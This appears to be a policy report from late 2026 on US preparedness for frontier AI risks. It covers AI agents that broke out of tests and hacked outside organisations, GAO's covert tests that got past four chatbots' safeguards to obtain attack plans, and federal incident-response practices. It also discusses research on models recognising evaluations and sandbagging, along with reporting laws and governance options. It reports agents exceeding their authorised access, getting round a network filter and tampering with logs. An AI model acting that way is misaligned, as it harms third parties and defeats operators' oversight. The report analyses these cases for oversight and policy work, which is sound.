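AISI's incident and the smaller Anthropic cases are better explained by a general tendency than by faulty tests. AISI had provided the internet connection on purpose, so a mistaken connection can't explain its incident. The visa forms and the police tip didn't come from an instruction to attack anything, but they look more like carelessness than determination. Anthropic thinks the model behind the police tip was only producing example text for its task.

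Agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about 0.004% of its runs, or 1 in 23,500. The two rates are not closely comparable, because AISI was counting less serious actions and its exercise gave the agents far more opportunity to take them. Neither rate measures how often products on sale fail. At the lower rate, a million similar runs would still produce about 43 break-ins, so a developer can't rely on rarity alone.

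Newer models seem less likely to take harmful actions. In a simulated version of a misconfigured hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still high. Before acting, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it isn't clear what they would do on the real internet.

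The extent of this tendency is also disputed. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's agents, however, worked together and tried to tamper with logs, though apparently to do well on a test. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

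Both explanations are largely right. The faulty tests explain how the agents came to reach real victims, and the models' tendencies explain why they sometimes went ahead. The tendencies probably matter more to a planner, because a laboratory can disconnect its test machines from real systems, but a business that wants an agent to book freight or fix software has to give it access to some. Still, a tendency to finish the task even when doing so harms other people is a narrower problem than a tendency to seek power, and these incidents give little evidence of power-seeking.

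Most of this evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), although the first signs appeared in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks.

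It would also help to count how often models act outside their authorised limits. Representative Greg Casar complained to Anthropic that it had not told him how many times a model in internal use had done so in the past year. The share of everyday tasks in which this happens would be better evidence of a general tendency than any number of hacking tests.

### The ten federal practices

The October guidance contains ten practices in five stages. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

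- **Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict it to an approved list of network connections, and expect it to find any mistakes in the set-up. They should have a quick way to stop it, rehearse using it, and begin a run only when senior leaders accept the risk.
- **Detect (3 and 4).** They should define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software around it, the machines and the network. The agent must not be able to reach the monitors or the logs. Operators should also attack their own monitors to see whether they fail.
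- **Respond (5 and 6).** They should preserve the model and tamper-resistant logs, including a record of actions that the system blocked. They should shut down the agent automatically, pause similar ones, and cancel any passwords it obtained.
- **Recover (7).** Before restarting, operators should rebuild from clean copies and replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it. If it happened during training, the repair must not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or make it harder to spot.
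- **Report (8 to 10).** They should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, notify the government, and share what they can with the public.

Several of these recommendations address what went wrong in 2026. A strict list of approved connections would probably have prevented Anthropic's break-ins. The advice to check important facts with people and with models from a different family is also sound. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

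All ten practices are voluntary, although companies may have separate legal duties to report an incident. Lawyers summarizing the practices in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. That would give companies a reason to follow them, but only after someone has been harmed enough to sue.

The guidance offers much less to the organisations that agents break into. TechRadar's article notes that none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time of the break-in. A developer can cancel only the passwords it controls, so a hospital or water utility has to cancel its own once it learns that it needs to. Utilities should therefore keep their logs for much longer than 90 days and publish a contact that an AI company can find.

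The speed of agent failures may be the hardest problem. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that these failures could unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator rights over several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to Willison's timeline. Automatic shutdown works well for an agent in a test, because stopping it hurts no one. If an agent controls pumps or assigns intensive care beds, automatic shutdown is safe only if staff can immediately take over by hand.

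## Getting early warning: model tests, intelligence and incident reports

Developers took weeks or months to discover some of the 2026 agent incidents, so planners can't count on hearing about a dangerous AI system as soon as it causes trouble. Planners can get warning from tests of models before release, intelligence on hostile users and foreign developers, and reports of incidents and near-misses.

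| Source of warning | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | What a model can do, and how easily testers get past its safeguards | Whether anyone wants to misuse it, or how it behaves in settings nobody tested |
| Intelligence | Who intends harm, which tools they use and how far they have got | People who plan alone and offline, or abilities nobody has used yet |
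| Incident and near-miss reports | What has gone wrong with real systems | Anything that hasn't happened yet, or that nobody noticed or chose to report |

Model tests usually give the most warning, because they can happen before a model's public release. Incident reports give the least, but they are the hardest to dismiss as speculation.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. They randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms resisted, for example by refusing requests, but according to MeriTalk, the investigators still got usable information from each one in less than 12 hours.

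GAO released the results on 18 November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. It withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform produced each plan. GAO consulted experts, visited sites and judged the plans "largely viable". However, the plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

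GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't be used to rank the platforms. The investigators also combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, and they didn't test every instruction. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack but didn't assess whether the attack would succeed.

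Getting past safeguards in four out of four tries proves that they can fail, but leaves the failure rate very uncertain. If a tester had only a 47% chance of getting through on each platform, all four tries would still succeed about one time in twenty.

The best objection came from Anthropic, which replied that GAO had no comparison without AI and so didn't measure uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. GAO also wrote that AI had produced plans in hours that could have taken weeks or months, but it said measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, so the time saving is an informed guess. GAO could check it fairly cheaply by giving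 a second team the same scenarios and only a search engine.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the investigators wrote those requests to get past an older model, and a real attacker would rewrite them after each refusal. OpenAI also complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its moderation policies differ for paid US accounts, like the ones GAO used, because they carry a lower risk than free or foreign accounts. That explanation isn't very reassuring, since a terrorist in the United States could also pay for an account.

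One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had produced harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected to something safer. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. Persistence greatly helps an attacker. If a safeguard stopped 99% of harmful requests, and each request were independent, someone who made 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

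The tests also gave some evidence on whether companies notice a user who is planning an attack. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, wants companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. A company that sees someone spend hours on an attack plan may be the only one able to warn the police.

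### How model tests can mislead

Tests become less useful as models improve. AISI's longest cyber tasks, for example, are already too easy for the newest models. A planner who sees scores of 98% this year and 99% next year might conclude that little has changed, even though the newer model could be far more dangerous.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test may not exploit that knowledge, but van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that models could do badly on dangerous questions and normally on others when researchers instructed them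 to. Recognising a test could also change a model's behaviour without such an instruction, and this may explain part of the newer Claude models' better behaviour in Anthropic's simulated hacking test.

Tests that check only an agent's final result can also miss mistakes made along the way. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies these tests, gives the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake in the process. A tester would find the mistake only by reading every step.

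Developers also evaluate most of their own models. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a witness named Ramzanali argued that voluntary self-certification doesn't match the scale of the danger. Outside evaluators help, but developers can limit their access or stop using them. Evaluators who depend on a developer for their next contract also have some reason to be lenient.

Open-weight models need a different kind of test, because nobody can recall a model once it is released, even if the testers missed a danger. Testers should measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed and with the best tools that users are likely to give it.

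### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The main federal body that tests models before release is the Commerce Department's CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its access depends on voluntary agreements with companies. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

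CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, is now also acting director of CAISSI.

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISSI kept testing models for the government. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told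 the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think staff closer to the President could get more attention and perhaps more money. Both are possible. The Associated Press reports a fear of interference but no known case of it. But the end of publication makes interference much harder for outsiders to detect.

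Keeping test results secret makes the tests less useful as a warning, because a state health department or a water utility can't prepare for a new danger if it never learns the result. There is a good case for keeping the methods secret, since a detailed account of a model's abilities could help attackers. But GAO published its conclusions without its prompts, and CAISI could do the same in a one-page notice for each model it tests.

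### Intelligence on hostile users and foreign developers

Even a perfect test of a model can't show who wants to use it to cause harm. AI companies can sometimes spot these people through activity on user accounts. In 2025, Anthropic caught a group that it linked to the Chinese state using Claude for espionage. Sen. Hassan's office published a letter asking officials how the government would respond to such attacks.

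The government doesn't seem to have a clear picture of how extremists use AI. In a March 2026 letter, members of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that threats from this use "are not well understood". They asked GAO to examine how intelligence and law enforcement agencies work with technology companies to detect it. A bill introduced by Sen. Rick Scott would require the Department of Homeland Security to publish a yearly assessment of terrorist organisations that use AI, according to a press release from his office (*Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations*, 2026). Because the bill covers designated organisations, the assessment could miss lone attackers.

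AI companies cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. These users have no account to suspend and leave no chat history with the developer, so investigators have to rely on older kinds of evidence, such as unusual purchases, tips from acquaintances and traces on victims' networks. If more attackers move to open-weight models, AI companies may report fewer hostile users while the actual number rises.

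US officials usually can't test foreign developers' models before release, but they can test published ones afterwards. GovConExec reports that CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the American models did better on almost every measure. That comparison is now old, since the American models included GPT-5. It also can't show what a foreign laboratory or army keeps secret, so planners need intelligence on a country's chips, data centres and researchers, and on what its armed forces are buying.

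### Who has to report an incident

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent escaped a test and broke into someone else's systems, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. They describe these state and European duties:

- **California.** Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The limit is 24 hours after discovery if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
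- **New York and Illinois.** The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the limit to 72 hours.
- **The European Union.** Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under California's law, reportable incidents are mostly events that cause death or injury, although they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent breakout so far has clearly met it, so the three laws might not have required any reports about the 2026 incidents.

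The European definition of a serious incident is uncertain too. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But the attack arguably wasn't a serious incident under the Act, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious property damage or violation of fundamental rights. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

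Without a clear duty to report incidents, companies choose when and how to disclose them. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

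Near-misses get even less attention, although they are probably the best source of early warning because nobody has to be hurt first. Aviation has a good model. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. A similar scheme for AI would need to protect companies that report without excusing them from warning the victims.

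Even prompt incident reports can be hard to use. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of a NIST workshop, an AI system may respond differently to similar conditions, which makes an incident difficult to reproduce. The records may also belong to a cloud provider or reseller that has no obligation to share them. Workshop participants suggested a common report format, as well as contracts that require suppliers to keep evidence and notify customers. A hospital can ask for these contract terms without waiting for Congress to act.

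Members of Congress have also proposed investigation boards in two bills, neither of which is law. Senator Edward Markey's bill would create a five-member board to investigate major cyber incidents and AI risks. In the House, the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board inside CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The House board could not regulate or punish anyone, and its findings could not make anyone liable. That might encourage companies to speak openly, but a board without power to obtain records would depend on companies to volunteer them.

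The administration is working on its own reporting protocol. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and vice chair of the President's AI task force, described progress at a 12 November meeting towards national standards for developers to report safety incidents. CNA reports that the group also discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The account of the meeting doesn't mention a definition of an incident, a deadline or a penalty. To improve on the state laws, the protocol would have to cover breakouts that hurt nobody.

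### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack with one another or the government. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has lapsed twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). One lapse came during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Congress revived the law, and in late November 2026 it was in force but due to expire on 11 December.

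Companies can still share information during a lapse, but their lawyers may advise against it until the protection returns. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would renew the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Renewal has stalled in the Senate, partly because Senator Rand Paul insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

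Renewing the law would help most with reports of AI-assisted hacking. It would probably help less with reports of control incidents in which an agent spent money or contacted strangers without attacking a network, because the law deals with cyber threats. Congress would need to protect those reports separately.

### Warning signs and what to do about them

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and officials can agree on what to do more easily before a crisis than during one. The more an action costs, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. A $10 million precaution that would prevent $2 billion of harm is worth taking if the chance of that harm is above 0.5%. If the precaution costs $500 million, the chance has to be above 25%. Officials can therefore take cheap, easily reversed actions on weak evidence, and wait for stronger or independent evidence before taking expensive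 ones.

The following list is a sample, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Warning sign | Decision it should trigger |
|---|---|
| The best models pass 80% of a danger test | CAISSI stops treating the test as evidence of safety and commissions a harder one |
| A laboratory trial finds that novices with AI succeed twice as often as those without it | Homeland Security redoes its estimate of biological risk, and Health and Human Services brings forward purchases of respirators |
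| DNA screening software misses more than 5% of test orders that AI has redesigned | NIST requires a patch and suppliers review similar orders by hand until they have it |
| An open-weight model takes over a simulated industrial control system | CISA tells utilities to disconnect equipment they can't patch and to rehearse manual operation within 30 days |
| Two AI companies independently report that the same group is planning an attack | The FBI opens an investigation and alerts the likely targets |
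| Three utilities report the same fault in one AI model within a week | Regulators tell every utility that uses the model to switch to its manual fallback |
| An AI assessment of an enemy attack conflicts with an independent sensor | Commanders treat the attack as unconfirmed and contact the other side |
| An agent keeps running after its operator tries to shut it down | The developer stops all similar agents, cloud companies search for copies, and the White House convenes its crisis team |

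Some of these decisions need powers the agencies lack. CISA can advise a private utility to disconnect a controller but generally can't order it to, and NIST's new screening rules apply only to suppliers that want federal certification. Planners should mark such gaps on the list and name an official for each decision. They also need to review the list every few months, because a sign that seems remote when they list it may already have appeared. For example, an open-weight model may already be able to take over AISI's simulated industrial control system, since a closed model did so in spring 2026.

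## Choosing between voluntary commitments, binding rules and a slower pace

Many AI dangers are easiest to reduce inside the companies that build the models. A developer can retrain a model, restrict who uses it or delay its release. Once anyone can download the model, or thousands of businesses depend on it, officials have only slower and more expensive options.

The US government mostly leaves these decisions to the companies. It could instead rely more on outside audits, impose legal duties, require a licence before release, or try to get all developers to slow down together. It can combine these options, and a planner doesn't have to take a position on all of them at once.

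### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that became the Accord, according to Semafor reporting (cited in Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

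Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of controls and audits:

- Technical controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to ensure that models don't break into other systems.
- An internal oversight team, which checks that the controls work and gets problems fixed.
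- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, which makes its own check of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

The best argument for self-policing is that developers know their models better than any regulator does and can stop a training run the same day. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to CNN (2026).

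The Hugging Face attack gives good reason for doubt, because a team at OpenAI had seen warning signs that the leaders handling a related incident didn't know about. The Accord's second and fourth layers might have helped with that. But companies can also drop a promise when it becomes too hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

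The Accord may have a little more force than "voluntary" implies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised its compliance but didn't comply might face a case if someone found out.

### Who audits the auditors?

An outside auditor can notice things that a company's own staff miss or would rather not report. For example, outside testers of GPT-6 Astra reported more mixed results on its hacking ability than OpenAI did.

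The Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Until they set those standards, a clean report on one company may mean much less than a clean report on another. A company could also choose a lenient auditor.

Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to financial regulation as a model. Listed US companies also choose and pay their auditors. After that arrangement failed badly at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 that inspects audit firms and can punish them. AI auditing has no such board, and creating one would probably strengthen the Accord's third layer more than asking companies for more promises.

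### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

Channel NewsAsia reports that the Force set up three committees at its first meeting, on 15 October. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. A separate working group under Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross oversees the Accord.

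The Force has 120 days to report to the President, so its report is due around mid-February 2027 if the period began with that meeting. The report is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times, the reported charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches. But participants in the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account relayed by NDTV.

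The Force also commissioned a risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which David Sacks chairs. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that nearly all of the council's first 13 members were current or former heads of major technology companies, and that almost no university scientists were included. The members understand the industry, but several may have a financial interest in what the study concludes. Planners should check whether the study relies on evidence that outsiders can examine.

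By late November, the Force had apparently published no findings. The most visible result was a Justice Department task force announced on 5 November and described in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will coordinate prosecutions involving AI and advise on legislation. It also takes over the work of an earlier task force that the administration created to challenge state AI laws in court.

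### What the state laws require

The main binding rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

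California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below a catastrophe on the CNAS scale. The lower threshold is probably sensible, because a company that waited for signs of a national disaster would act too late.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and assigns oversight to an office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds outside audits. All three laws also require incident reports.

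The best argument for legal duties is that they apply even to the least careful company, and still apply when keeping a promise becomes inconvenient. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary information-sharing to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from transparency. A developer has the most to lose from disclosure when it discovers that its best model is dangerous.

Critics reply that legislators are writing rules for a technology that may look very different in two years. Egan and colleagues concede that most early proposals will have to rely on projections. California partly avoids this problem by letting each company write its own plan, but a company can then comply with a weak one. The penalties are also small. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, just large enough to face the full set of duties, takes in that much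 in less than a day.

### What the November election changed

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. They will run the committees and be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

That makes closer oversight likely but new laws much less so. Trump can still veto any bill (Revell 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about what they want. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* suggests that comprehensive legislation may be out of reach before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident. AI provisions have a better chance in a bill that has to pass, such as the yearly defence bill.

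Several federal proposals are competing:

- Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person.
- Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, have also drafted a Great American AI Act. It appeared in the same week in June as OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.
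- The White House has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

The election makes it much less likely that Congress will override the state laws, since most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Developers should therefore expect to comply with the California, New York and Illinois laws for some time.

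Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without telling them how, but it works much less well for catastrophes. A million deaths would cost more than $8 trillion at the value per life used in Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk, and no developer could pay that. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid harms larger than that, unless the law also requires insurance or sets standards in advance.

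Subpoenas may matter sooner than any of these bills. A committee could use one to find out how often a company's models exceed their authorised limits in everyday use. Representative Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't told him this.

### Licences and limits on release

A licensing system would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model above some level of ability. Some Democrats have proposed federal charters for AI companies, like the ones banks have.

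The United States has a voluntary framework under an executive order from June 2026. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after the industry and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The framework was confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

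The case for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because any check has to come before release.

There are several good objections to licensing. An American licence wouldn't stop people from downloading a Chinese model. A licensing office would need staff who can judge frontier models, and the federal testing centre's budget is small. A slow approval process would also be harder on small companies than on large ones.

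A licence for release might also come too late. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests, and one of Anthropic's models was an unreleased research model. To prevent incidents like these, the government would have to regulate how companies train and test models internally, which is much more intrusive than licensing releases. An audit of the test set-up would probably bring much of the same benefit with less delay.

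### Slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed his call, but Trump dismissed such concerns as the work of "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter, also argues for a slower pace.

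The main argument for coordination is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, even if they would all prefer a slower pace. An agreement would prevent most of those losses.

Any agreement on the pace of AI development would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can see a large data centre but can't easily detect a better training method. An agreement among competitors to delay products could also break antitrust law, so the government would probably have to approve it. The United States and China have agreed on a channel to discuss AI incidents, but this falls far short of an agreement on pace.

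Companies have already paused some work voluntarily. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round a network filter, OpenAI paused other training and use of its most capable models with software tools. It also reportedly shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

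These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work without a law or an agreement. But most were short or partial, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused only after incidents had happened. A pause that begins when a model crosses a threshold agreed in advance would be more useful, because it could start before anyone is hacked.

### Is speed a form of safety?

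The administration's main argument against stricter rules is strategic. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. China is close enough to take the lead if American companies slow down.
2. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one.
3. Binding rules or a slower pace would cost the United States a significant part of its lead.
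4. The danger avoided by staying ahead is greater than the danger added by moving fast.
5. The United States is therefore safer if its companies move as fast as they can.

China does seem to be close, as the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in AISI's hacking tests in June. A year-long American pause could easily use up a lead of that size, while a two-week pause would use up about a tenth of it at most. The loss could be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and might slow down too. But AISI's figure doesn't cover models that a Chinese laboratory or the Chinese army keeps secret.

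Whether a Chinese lead in AI would be more dangerous than an American one depends on the type of risk. For military uses, it matters who has the better technology. CNAS also considers China an especially likely place for an AI accident. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. Being first doesn't protect a country from faults in its own models, and may expose it to them sooner. The American lead also hasn't stopped criminals from using cheap Chinese models, though it does give American defenders better tools for finding software flaws.

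The claim that rules slow AI development is weak for some rules and strong for others. California's law has been in force throughout 2026, and American developers have kept releasing more capable models. Audits and incident reports mostly take up the time of people who aren't building the next model. A 30-day review delays a release, but the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. A slow licensing system or a long pause could slow development much more.

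The hardest question is whether staying ahead reduces the danger more than speed increases it. The simple calculation in the table shows what the answer depends on, using only invented numbers. The last column multiplies the chance that each country leads by the chance of a catastrophe if it does, and adds the two results.

| Invented case | Chance that China leads | Chance of catastrophe if China leads | Chance of catastrophe if the US leads | Overall chance |
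|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2.6% |
| The US slows alone | 30% | 5% | 1% | 2.2% |
| The US slows alone and China gains more | 40% | 5% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Both countries slow | 20% | 2.5% | 1% | 1.3% |

In the second row, slowing down is safer even though it makes a Chinese lead more likely. That advantage disappears if slowing down raises the chance of a Chinese lead to 40%, as in the third row, or if a Chinese lead carries a 9% chance of catastrophe instead of 5%. Reasonable people could disagree about whether slowing down is safer.

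The example also assumes that a slower pace halves the danger from American models. That would be true only if companies used the extra time to improve their safeguards. Otherwise, the slower pace would just postpone the same danger.

So this is a decent argument against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against audits, incident reports and short pauses after an accident, which would give up little of the lead. It counts against a slowdown that China joins only because nobody knows how to verify one. Egan and colleagues add that a serious accident could set American AI back for years, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. If they are right, managing the risk also helps the United States keep its lead.

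### How much risk would officials accept?

The trade-off between danger and leadership also depends on how much risk people are willing to take. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed national security practitioners on this question for the Institute for Security and Technology, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and 111 people completed it. Of these, 87% had worked in the US government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

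The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. Of those who answered both questions, 61% thought the chance of AI causing one was equal to or greater than the highest chance they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI.

This doesn't mean most of them thought a catastrophe was likely. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of respondents put the chance by 2050 at 5% or more. If the same people answered all the questions, at least a fifth put the chance below 5% but still didn't consider it comfortably acceptable, which is reasonable when the loss is 10 million lives.

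The result has several limits. The respondents weren't a random sample of officials, and people who worry about AI may have been keener to answer 70 questions about it. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. "At or above" includes anyone whose estimate equalled their limit, which can easily happen when people choose round numbers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also supported the work. On the other hand, the survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so the same people might be more worried now.

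The survey also offers some support for binding rules. Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% (about 39 people) favoured mandatory regulation, but their answers don't show which rules they had in mind.

### Which rules to prepare now

Outside audits that use a common method, a legal duty to report breakouts, and a requirement to keep logs would all be worth having whether or not the United States is in a race with China, so planners can choose them before settling that argument. These measures would also produce the evidence needed to decide on stricter ones.

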